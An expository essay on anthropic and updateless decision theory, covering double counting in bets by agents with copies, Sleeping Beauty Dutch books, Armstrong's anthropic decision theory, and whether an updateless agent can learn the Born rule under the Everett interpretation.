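The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evidential agents who care about their copies should not update at all. In one example, Alice thinks a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false. She consults a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time, and it shows "true". She can accept a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If she is 99 per cent confident that the statement is true, she should refuse.

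Suppose, however, that N copies of Alice around the universe face the same decision, and that she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and all of those choose as she does. If it is false, only 0.01N do. After updating to 99 per cent, she calculates

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N

and accepts. She has used the calculator's reliability once to form her credence and again to count the copies who will bet with her. As a result, she bets as if she were 99.99 per cent confident. If she keeps her prior credence of one half, the bet is worth about −$4.50N and she refuses. Without updating, she accepts only bets that are favourable at 99 per cent, so the count of copies alone gives the calculator its proper influence.

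Christiano considers the Everett interpretation the best reason to think there are many such copies. If quantum events cause the calculator's errors, its two answers appear in branches with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and no copying machine is needed. But the statement has the same truth value in every branch. Caring about every branch therefore does not remove the double counting in this case, although it does in the green-room bet with a quantum coin.

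Double counting can also expose Alice to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, sets out an example by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Alice wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. With round numbers, the bets are as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
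|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday, before the toss | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| Total if she accepts everything | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50. The value of the second bet depends on Alice's credence in heads when she wakes and on which bets she counts. Her credence may be one half (making her a "halfer") or one third (a "thirder"). She may count only the bet in front of her, or she may count both bets after tails because she will make the same choice each time she wakes.

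| Credence in heads | Counts one waking's bet | Counts both wakings' bets |
|---|---|---|
| One half | −$6.50 | −$3.50 |
| One third | −$2.33 | $1.67 |

Only a thirder who counts both bets accepts the bet. A halfer who counts both bets always accepts the same bets as a thirder who counts one, because each allows for the second waking once. A thirder who counts both bets allows for it twice. A reader of DiGiovanni's post compared this to following two recipes for purple paint that add the red at different stages, and so adding the red twice.

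According to *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), if a bettor instead follows the Kelly criterion, which maximises the growth rate of her wealth, her strategies before and during the experiment agree and she is safe from Dutch books. This does not help an agent that wants to maximise the total number of dollars or happy people.

### Deciding without a probability of heads

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, leaves out the disputed probabilities. He notes that over many repetitions of the experiment, tails accounts for half the trials but two thirds of the wakings. The accurate credence in heads is therefore one half if one counts trials and one third if one counts wakings, but the frequencies do not determine which to count. His theory uses only the coin's ordinary probability, the agent's preferences, and the links between her choice and her copies' choices.

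Her preferences then determine how she bets. Suppose that at each waking Alice can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total winnings of all her wakings, a policy of buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x

and she buys at any price below 67 cents. If she cares about the average winnings per waking in her world, the policy is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, and she stops at 50 cents. The first Alice bets like someone with a credence of one third in heads and the second like someone with a credence of one half, though neither has such a credence. Armstrong adds that "selfish" is ambiguous when an agent has copies, and that different definitions lead to different decisions.

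With a quantum coin, "the average in her world" is ambiguous too. If Alice averages within each branch and then weights the branches, she still pays at most 50 cents. If she averages over all the wakings in both branches, weighted by branch weight, she pays up to 67 cents, like someone who cares about the total. This is because her choice doesn't change the number of wakings.

For copies that are not quite identical, Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' choices are related that come true if the agents hold them. For example, if the people who draw green marbles all expect each other to answer alike, and decide on that basis, they will answer alike. They then compare −$20 with $0 and refuse the bet. Armstrong describes the theory as a version of updateless decision theory for problems about self-location. He claims that following it brings certain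 gains, but not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

The approach avoids double counting because Alice does not update when she wakes. It shows that she can bet without a credence in heads, but not that she has no reasonable credence in heads. Someone could therefore still keep both evidential decision theory and updating, and defend the bets that result.

### A defence of updating

DiGiovanni defends both. He argues that Alice's belief about a coin should not depend on whether she is altruistic, or on whether she treats her act as evidence about other people's acts. But the double-counting argument makes her belief depend on these two things. A selfish Alice who updates on the calculator gets the right odds, and so does an altruistic Alice who counts only what she causes.

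In reply to the Dutch book, he distinguishes two situations. If Alice can commit herself on Sunday, she sees that the two kinds of bet together guarantee a loss, and commits to accepting only the first. If she cannot, she wakes up believing that tails is likely, and given that belief, the second bet is good. She could see the guaranteed loss only from Sunday's point of view, which she no longer has. He makes the same distinction for the mugging, where an agent should commit to paying if it has the chance, but may refuse if it first hears of the game after tails.

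He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Two people can each act rationally and together produce a result that is worse for both. Hedden thinks the same is true of one person at different times. If so, it should also be true of two successors in different branches, who have even less opportunity to cooperate.

Agents that do not update can also face Dutch books. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one that works against both halfers and thirders. It requires an agent whose choice is evidence about what she would do on different but symmetrical information. A simple example uses the payoffs from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). Suppose a draw has three equally likely results. Alice wakes once in room 1 after the first, once in room 2 after the second, and once in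 each room in turn after the third, with her memory erased in between. At each waking she chooses Left, which pays $3 if the result was the first or second, or Right, which pays $2 per waking if it was the third.

Beforehand, always choosing Left is worth 2/3 × $3 = $2, and always choosing Right is worth 1/3 × 2 × $2, or about $1.33. In room 1, she rules out the second result and gives the other two a credence of one half each. Left is now worth $1.50. Right is worth $2, because she expects to choose the same way in room 2. She therefore chooses Right in both rooms and does worse on average. She only eliminated a result that her observation excludes, but her choice in room 1 was also evidence of what she would have done after that result. DiGiovanni is therefore right that giving up the thirder's update isn't enough. UDT1.1 avoids the mistake because it eliminates no results and compares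 policies for both rooms.

His reply to those who think a plan should always be judged by its prior value works less well for quantum coins. He sees no reason to keep giving weight to the world where the coin landed the other way, because that world "simply doesn't exist". If the coin is quantum and Everett was right, that world does exist. If Alice cares about both branches, she would then value the waking bet in the Dutch book at −$3.50 wherever she thought she was, and would refuse it while remaining a thirder. She would accept the bet only if she were indifferent to the other branch, so his defence would depend on what she cares about as well as what she believes.

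Indifference to other branches can have odd results too. Suppose Alice cares only about how much a charity receives. She can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. If she wins, she can cheaply make 1,000 copies of herself with her present evidence. If she favours possibilities in proportion to the number of copies they contain, planning to make the copies raises her credence in winning to 10.01/11, or 91 per cent. She then expects the ticket to bring the charity $91, so she buys it instead of donating the $10. If the lottery is quantum and she cares about the charity in every branch, the ticket's expected donation, weighted across branches, is $1 whatever she believes about her location, so she gives the $10 directly.

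In the comments under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai also worried that agents who foresee such conflicts will tend to make themselves updateless, so most later agents will descend from ones that did. If updating is correct, it seems strange that almost nobody will be doing it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents will have stopped updating because their predecessors committed them to being updateless, and nobody has done this to him. His answer is consistent, but it makes whether he should update depend on something his predecessors happened not to do.

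### When the choice itself branches

All these arguments assume that copies with the same evidence make the same choice. Quantum noise can make that assumption false. If a quantum event in Alice's brain can change her decision, the tails branch divides further, and she pays in some parts of it and refuses in others. She could also do this deliberately by letting a second quantum coin decide.

Dai's algorithm is a program that returns one output for each input, so noise can be added in two ways. The random event can be part of the input, in which case Alice's successors have different inputs and a single policy specifies an action for each. Or the event can be a fault that occurs after the program has returned its output, in which case her procedure outputs the decision to pay, but her body occasionally fails to carry it out. In both cases, the branches share one procedure, but an observer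 who sees one successor refuse cannot infer that the others refused.

The state before the split then determines only the share f of the tails branch, by weight, in which Alice pays. Suppose Omega's model is subject to the same kind of noise and pays in a share f of the heads branch. The policy is worth

0.5 × f × $10,000 − 0.5 × f × $100 = $4,950 × f

With 1 per cent noise, this comes to about $4,900. Noise reduces the benefit of paying but does not remove it, so Alice should still make f as large as she can.

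Other versions of Omega would reward Alice for deliberately randomizing her choice. If Omega pays the full $10,000 whenever f is above one half, Alice does best by paying in just over half of the tails branch, a policy worth almost $4,975. Omega can prevent this by rewarding only those who are practically certain to pay.

Noise causes more trouble for evidential agents, because an act may no longer be evidence of anything. Suppose that Alice, in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, is unsure whether she is the kind of person who pays 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent of the time. If she thinks the two equally likely, the probability that her other side pays is about 98 per cent if she pays and 2 per cent if she refuses, so she pays. If she already knows that she is the first kind, the probability is 99 per cent whatever she does now. Paying then just costs her $100, and an evidential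 agent would rather refuse. An updateless agent avoids this difficulty by choosing f itself. Paying with probability f on both sides is worth $9,900 × f in each branch, so the agent aims for an f of one.

In an appendix, DiGiovanni raises the related possibility that two agents could share all their evidence, know that they deliberate in exactly the same way, and still choose differently. The proof that evidential agents who do not update will follow the best prior plan assumes that this never happens. He says he knows of no peer-reviewed example, but quantum noise between deliberation and action seems to be a natural source of such cases.

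Randomness can also help copies that are otherwise identical. In Dai's game of choosing differently, suppose neither copy has a number. Any policy without randomness gives both the same answer and earns nothing. If each tosses her own quantum coin to choose between A and B, they differ in half of the resulting branches by weight, and the policy is worth $5 to each copy. If they can also exchange messages, they can each generate a string of random bits and agree that the one with the smaller number chooses A. With ten bits each, they get the same number in branches that make up 1/1,024 of the total weight.

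## Whether an agent that never updates can learn physics

Physicists accept the Born rule because the frequencies they record agree with it. They can test whether a quantum coin has branch weights of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails by tossing it a thousand times and checking whether about 900 tosses land heads. An updateless agent seems unable to learn from this test, because it gives every theory the same weight after the tosses as before. If Everett was right, it also still considers the branches where the coin landed heads 500 times, or never.

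An agent that updated would still face part of the difficulty. In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves distinguishes a practical problem about probability from an epistemic one. The practical problem is how to choose between, for example, a disaster in the spin-up branch and one in the spin-down branch, when either choice leads to one branch with a disaster and one without. The epistemic problem is how a record can support Everett's theory if the theory implies that every possible record occurs somewhere. Greaves points out that a one-world theory would have both problems if it listed the possible outcomes and left out their chances.

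### Dai's urn

*Towards a New Decision Theory* uses an urn example to argue that an agent can get the benefits of updating without updating. The urn contains five red and five white balls, which someone draws one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂ (1 − p) if it is white, so a perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. The world program runs through every possible order of draws, and before each draw it calls the agent's program S with the colours drawn so far.

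After one red ball, an updating agent discards the orders that begin with white. Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so it answers 4/9. An updateless agent discards nothing, but the world program calls S with the history "red" only in orders that begin with red. The agent's answer to that history has no effect on its score in the other orders, so they cannot change which answer is best. In the orders that do begin with red, the average score for the second draw is

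4/9 × log₂ p + 5/9 × log₂ (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 4/9. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so the best policy always gives the proportion of red balls among those left.

In Dai's sample run, the agent scores −7.98. It would get the same score for any order of the five red and five white balls, because its predictions amount to giving each of the 252 possible orders a probability of 1/252. An agent that ignored the record and always answered 0.5 would score −10. The updateless agent does better because its policy gives different answers to different histories, even though its weights on the possible orders never change. Dai adds that the agent could find approximately the right policy by generating random policies and calculating the average score of each.

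### Two theories and ten measurements

The agent in Dai's example knows what is in the urn, whereas a physicist has to find out the branch weights. Suppose a device shows "up" or "down", and Alice is considering two theories. Up has a weight of 0.5 on the first theory and 0.9 on the second. She gives each theory a prior weight of one half, runs the device ten times, and records nine ups. A bookmaker then offers her a bet that wins $1 if the second theory is right and loses L dollars if the first is right. A better experiment will settle the bet later.

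If Alice is updateless, she accepts or refuses according to the policy that was best before the first measurement. What the policy prescribes after nine ups matters only in branches with nine ups. On either theory there are ten such sequences, one for each position of the single down, and their total weight is

First theory: 10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00977

Second theory: 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.387

A policy of accepting the bet after nine ups is therefore worth

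0.5 × 0.387 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.00977 × L

This is positive if L is less than about $39.70. Alice bets as though the odds were 39.7 to 1 in favour of the second theory, exactly as an updating agent with the same prior would. She would also pay up to 89 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next result is up.

The calculation depends on how she weights the branches. Instead of using squared amplitudes, she could count every sequence of results equally or ask only whether each theory implies that somebody sees nine ups.

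| What Alice uses | First theory | Second theory | Odds for the second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared amplitude of the branches with nine ups | 0.00977 | 0.387 | 39.7 to 1 |
| Share of all 1,024 sequences | 0.00977 | 0.00977 | 1 to 1 |
| Whether anybody sees nine ups | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

If she counts sequences, no record can move her from even odds, because each sequence is one of 1,024 on both theories. She could still learn that up is possible, since a single up refutes a theory on which it never happens, but she could not learn how much weight it has. The lack of suitable weights is what prevents learning here, since an updating agent that counted sequences would also stay at even odds.

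Alice therefore needs branch weights for each theory before she knows which theory is right. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem is not quite enough, because it concerns an agent who is certain of Everett's theory. Greaves calls this certainty a useful idealisation and notes that nobody rational is certain of a physical theory. An agent who was certain of a theory could learn nothing about whether it was true.

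### Evidence for a branching theory

Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, try to explain how evidence works for someone who does not know whether the world branches. Their account cannot assume that Everett was right, because the evidence for quantum theory is itself in question. Greaves, in *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem*, says the method builds on the work of Savage, Bruno de Finetti and others, whose decision theory does not depend on any particular physics.

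Jansson summarises the argument in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*. If Alice's preferences about bets on branching events satisfy certain conditions, she acts as if she maximises expected utility using some set of weights. Under a few further conditions, and provided she is not dogmatic, she also acts as if there were a best set of weights that she could learn about.

A theorem of de Finetti's helps explain how that learning could work. Suppose the order of results does not matter to Alice, so she values a prize for "up, up, down" as much as the same prize for "down, up, up". If this holds for series of any length, she bets as though up had a fixed but unknown weight, with her confidence spread over the possible values. Each new result then shifts her confidence towards weights that fit the results so far. *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant* gives the corresponding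 formula for ordinary chances and notes that, after many trials, the agent's confidence is concentrated near the observed frequency. For example, if Alice starts with her confidence spread evenly over all weights from 0 to 1, she should pay up to 83 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next result is up after seeing nine ups in ten, and nearly 90 cents after 900 ups in 1,000.

Greaves and Myrvold conclude that statistical evidence can confirm a branching theory in the same way as a theory of chance. Suppose Alice is comparing Everett's theory, with a weight of 0.9 for up, with a one-world theory on which up has a chance of 0.9. If she gave every record probability 1 on Everett's theory because somebody sees it, nine ups in ten would favour that theory by 1 to 0.387, or about 2.6 to 1. Five ups in ten would favour it by about 670 to 1, which is absurd because they fit the value 0.9 very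 badly. Branch weights avoid this by giving each record the same number on both theories, so Alice learns about the value 0.9 without getting any evidence that the world branches.

An updateless agent can easily use this account. *On the Everettian epistemic problem* aims to show that the usual arguments for updating also support updating by branch weight. In one such argument, someone who wants accurate beliefs and chooses in advance how to respond to each possible observation will plan to update. An updateless agent carries out the best plan directly, as it does with Dai's urn.

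Greaves and Myrvold treat the claim that squared amplitudes are branch weights as a basic assumption of Everett's theory. Like Papineau, they say this leaves Everettians "no worse off" than anyone else in the philosophy of probability. According to Jansson, Wallace accepts this position as a fallback but thinks the Deutsch–Wallace argument does better. Dawid and Thebault (2014) argue that the Deutsch–Wallace approach is not empirically viable. Schwarz rejects both the decision-theoretic derivations and the idea that following branch weights is a basic norm of rationality. He suggests interpreting the weights as something like Humean chances, which summarise patterns in what happens rather than produce them.

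### Branches with misleading records

In *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics*, Hsu (2015) objects that Everett's theory contains vast numbers of observers whose records violate the Born rule. Everett called their branches "maverick." If all observers count equally, almost every physicist in a large enough set of experiments sees the Born rule fail.

Alice's device illustrates the problem. Suppose the second theory is right, so up has a weight of 0.9. Records with seven or fewer ups favour the first theory, so if Alice follows her policy, her successors in 968 of the 1,024 sequences bet on the wrong theory. Successors who see five ups bet on the wrong theory at about 165 to 1. But the misleading sequences together have only about 7 per cent of the weight. After a hundred measurements, nearly all sequences are misleading, and together they have about a millionth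 of the weight.

Hsu claims that nothing in the quantum state favors squared amplitude over other measures, but not that counting is correct. He thinks that attempts to derive the Born rule from how observers ought to reason are circular, because they assume an observer whose past already fits the rule. A physicist on a maverick branch would have no reason to believe quantum theory. One also cannot exclude maverick branches by supposing that nobody could live there, because decoherence is so much faster than any biological process that it could be far slower without harming life.

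The charge of circularity does not apply in the same way to an updateless agent. Such an agent does not assume that its own record is typical, because it chooses what to do after every possible record and accepts that its policy will fail in some branches. It also does not need to explain why its consciousness ended up in one branch rather than another. Hsu thinks that assigning a probability to ending up in a particular branch would require a self outside the quantum state. He compares such a self to an alien who plays a game on a quantum computer and experiences only one of the many histories the computer produces.

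However, the agent still cannot explain why 968 sequences should matter less than 56. Hsu adds that decoherence itself depends on small amplitudes being unimportant, since saying that branches are unlikely to interfere again is already a claim about probability. The agent may therefore need squared amplitudes even to identify the branches it will weight.

In *One world versus many* (2010), the physicist Adrian Kent criticises both Wallace's approach and that of Greaves and Myrvold. He uses simple models of branching universes to argue that branch weights could exist without having any role in rational decisions or in confirming theories. For example, suppose a programmer runs a simulated world and makes two copies of it whenever someone inside presses a button. One copy shows "up" and the other "down". The programmer also stores the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 in a file that the simulation never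 uses. The people inside would have no reason to bet according to those numbers, or to treat a record of nine ups as evidence for them.

Unlike the numbers in the file, amplitudes affect what happens through interference. This shows that they are physically real, but not that someone deciding what to do in a branch should use their squares as weights. An updateless agent has the same problem justifying those weights as any other agent. It can treat them as part of its preferences, as on the caring view, but then its ability to learn physics depends on what it happens to care about.

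Kent also argues that guiding decisions and supporting theories are logically separate roles. The weights might be right for choosing between bets but irrelevant to whether a record is evidence. The two roles are hard to separate in an updateless agent, because a record "supports" a theory for this agent only in the sense that the best policy bets more heavily on the theory after that record. If the weights are right for choosing policies, the agent needs nothing else in order to learn in this sense. Whether this counts as learning what the world is like is a separate question.

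### Learning only where one is

Adlam (2015) argues in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* that if Everett's theory is true, observing a result teaches Alice only which branch she is in. Adlam combines this with the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, the principle that learning only where you are in the world never makes it rational to change your beliefs about what the world is like. If both claims are right, no result can make it rational to become more confident of Everett's theory, because either the theory is false or the result should not have changed Alice's mind.

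Adlam supports the principle by considering what happens without it. Suppose Alice has a credence of 1 per cent that somebody is secretly and repeatedly duplicating her brain. If each possible copy counts separately and she rescales her credences to add up to one, her credence in the duplication hypothesis after N copies is N/(N + 99). It reaches 50 per cent after 99 copies and 99 per cent after 9,801, even though she has observed nothing relevant. Adlam claims that updating by branch weight has a similar flaw because it would make Alice steadily more confident that she is in a branching world.

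The claim about branch weights seems mistaken. When a branch of weight 0.5 splits, the weights of its parts still add up to 0.5, so the total weight assigned to the theory does not grow. The argument works only against someone who counts copies.

Even if the Relevance-Limiting Thesis is correct, an updateless agent does not violate it. After nine ups, Alice's weights on the two theories are still one half each. Her bets have changed, but only because she looked up a different part of the same policy.

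Adlam's second argument is harder for the updateless agent to avoid. Decision theory shows at most that it is rational to act as if one held certain beliefs, whereas scientists want to know what is true. She gives the example of being a brain in a vat. She pays almost no attention to this possibility when she acts, so a decision theorist would infer that she thinks it very unlikely. In fact, she says, she has no idea how likely it is and would not know what to do if it were true.

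She also extends Price's point about probability from decisions to beliefs. By definition, a chance ought to guide belief, but Everettians need a further argument that an amplitude should. This challenges Greaves and Myrvold's claim that Everettians are no worse off than others.

One possible response, proposed by Greaves and Wallace, is to value beliefs by their accuracy. Dai's urn agent does this, because its only goal is to score well on its predictions. Adlam replies that real people want other things too, and that there is no uniquely rational exchange rate between accuracy and, for example, money. A person who prefers resting to doing experiments is lazy but not irrational. That is a good reason not to infer someone's beliefs from all her actions, but it does not prevent an agent from having a separate set of predictions that it chooses only for their accuracy.

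### Bets that are hard to read as beliefs

An agent that cares only about its predictions can still give answers that do not look like beliefs. Suppose a reliable predictor adds one point to the score in Dai's game whenever the first ball is white, but only if the agent would have answered 0.9 after a first red ball. Answering 0.9 instead of 4/9 lowers the average score by about 0.92 points in the orders that begin with red. The orders that begin with white are equally common and gain one point, so the best policy is to answer 0.9. After seeing a red ball, an updateless agent therefore states a probability of 0.9 that the next ball is red, although only four of the nine remaining balls are red.

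This helps to explain why Yudkowsky found it hard to interpret Dai's algorithm in terms of belief. In his case of the red and green rooms, as in Armstrong's theory, the agent's odds depend on what it wants. If heads adds only nine copies in green rooms instead of a googolplex, an agent in the red room that wants the most money in total bets at even odds. One that wants the highest average per copy bets at 10 to 1 in favour of tails, because a dollar won after heads is averaged over ten copies.

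The results from Alice's device are easier to interpret because one successor makes the bet in each branch, the stakes affect only her, and nothing elsewhere depends on her answer. Her odds of 39.7 to 1 are therefore exactly those an updating agent would assign. Laboratory physics is usually like this, so an updateless agent can normally learn it in every way that affects its actions. When predictors or varying numbers of copies are involved, the agent's bets are a poor guide to what it has learned, and it would need to record its beliefs separately.

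### Beliefs about which computations run

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which the researcher Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2021, gives an updateless agent explicit beliefs about which computations the physical world runs and what those computations output. The agent's own program is one of these computations. The agent can believe that the world runs this program on the input "tails", instead of believing "I am in the tails branch". The first belief is about the world as a whole, and it can be true even if the world also runs the program on the input "heads".

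"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles uncertainty. A Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to every event, while an infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of probability distributions and judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set. For example, if the agent knows only that between 40 and 60 per cent of the balls in an urn are red, it values a ticket that pays $1 if a red ball is drawn at 40 cents. It also values a ticket that pays $1 if any other colour is drawn at 40 cents.

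A hypothesis in Kosoy's theory covers both the physical facts and the outputs of programs. A program counts as running if its output could not have been different while the physical facts stayed the same. Suppose that, according to the hypothesis, a lamp is on if a certain program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. If the lamp is on, the output must be 1, so the program counts as running. A rock that would be in the same state whatever the output was does not run the program. Kosoy calls the mathematical operation that performs this test the bridge transform.

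*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies the theory to a simple agent with a policy and a memory tape. The agent measures a quantum system, and everything evolves by the Schrödinger equation without collapse. The hypothesis uses the Born rule probabilities for each measurable quantity but leaves unspecified how the values of different quantities are correlated. It therefore contains every joint distribution that agrees with the Born rule for each quantity separately. The bridge transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which versions of itself are running and what is on their tapes.

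The result resembles the Everett interpretation, because versions of the agent with different records can run in the same world. But the agent can also assign probabilities to sets of branches, and its statistical predictions agree with textbook quantum theory. If Alice used this method, she could work out what her record of nine ups was evidence for without first deciding which successor she was.

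This answers Yudkowsky's worry better than it answers Kent or Hsu. The agent's beliefs can be stated separately from its bets, but the theory assumes the Born rule rather than deriving it. In its original form, the theory also restricts what an agent can value. It allows the agent to want a computation to run, but not to prefer that it doesn't run. Such an agent could not share the preference of Price's hospital patient, who would rather that no legless copy of him existed in any branch.
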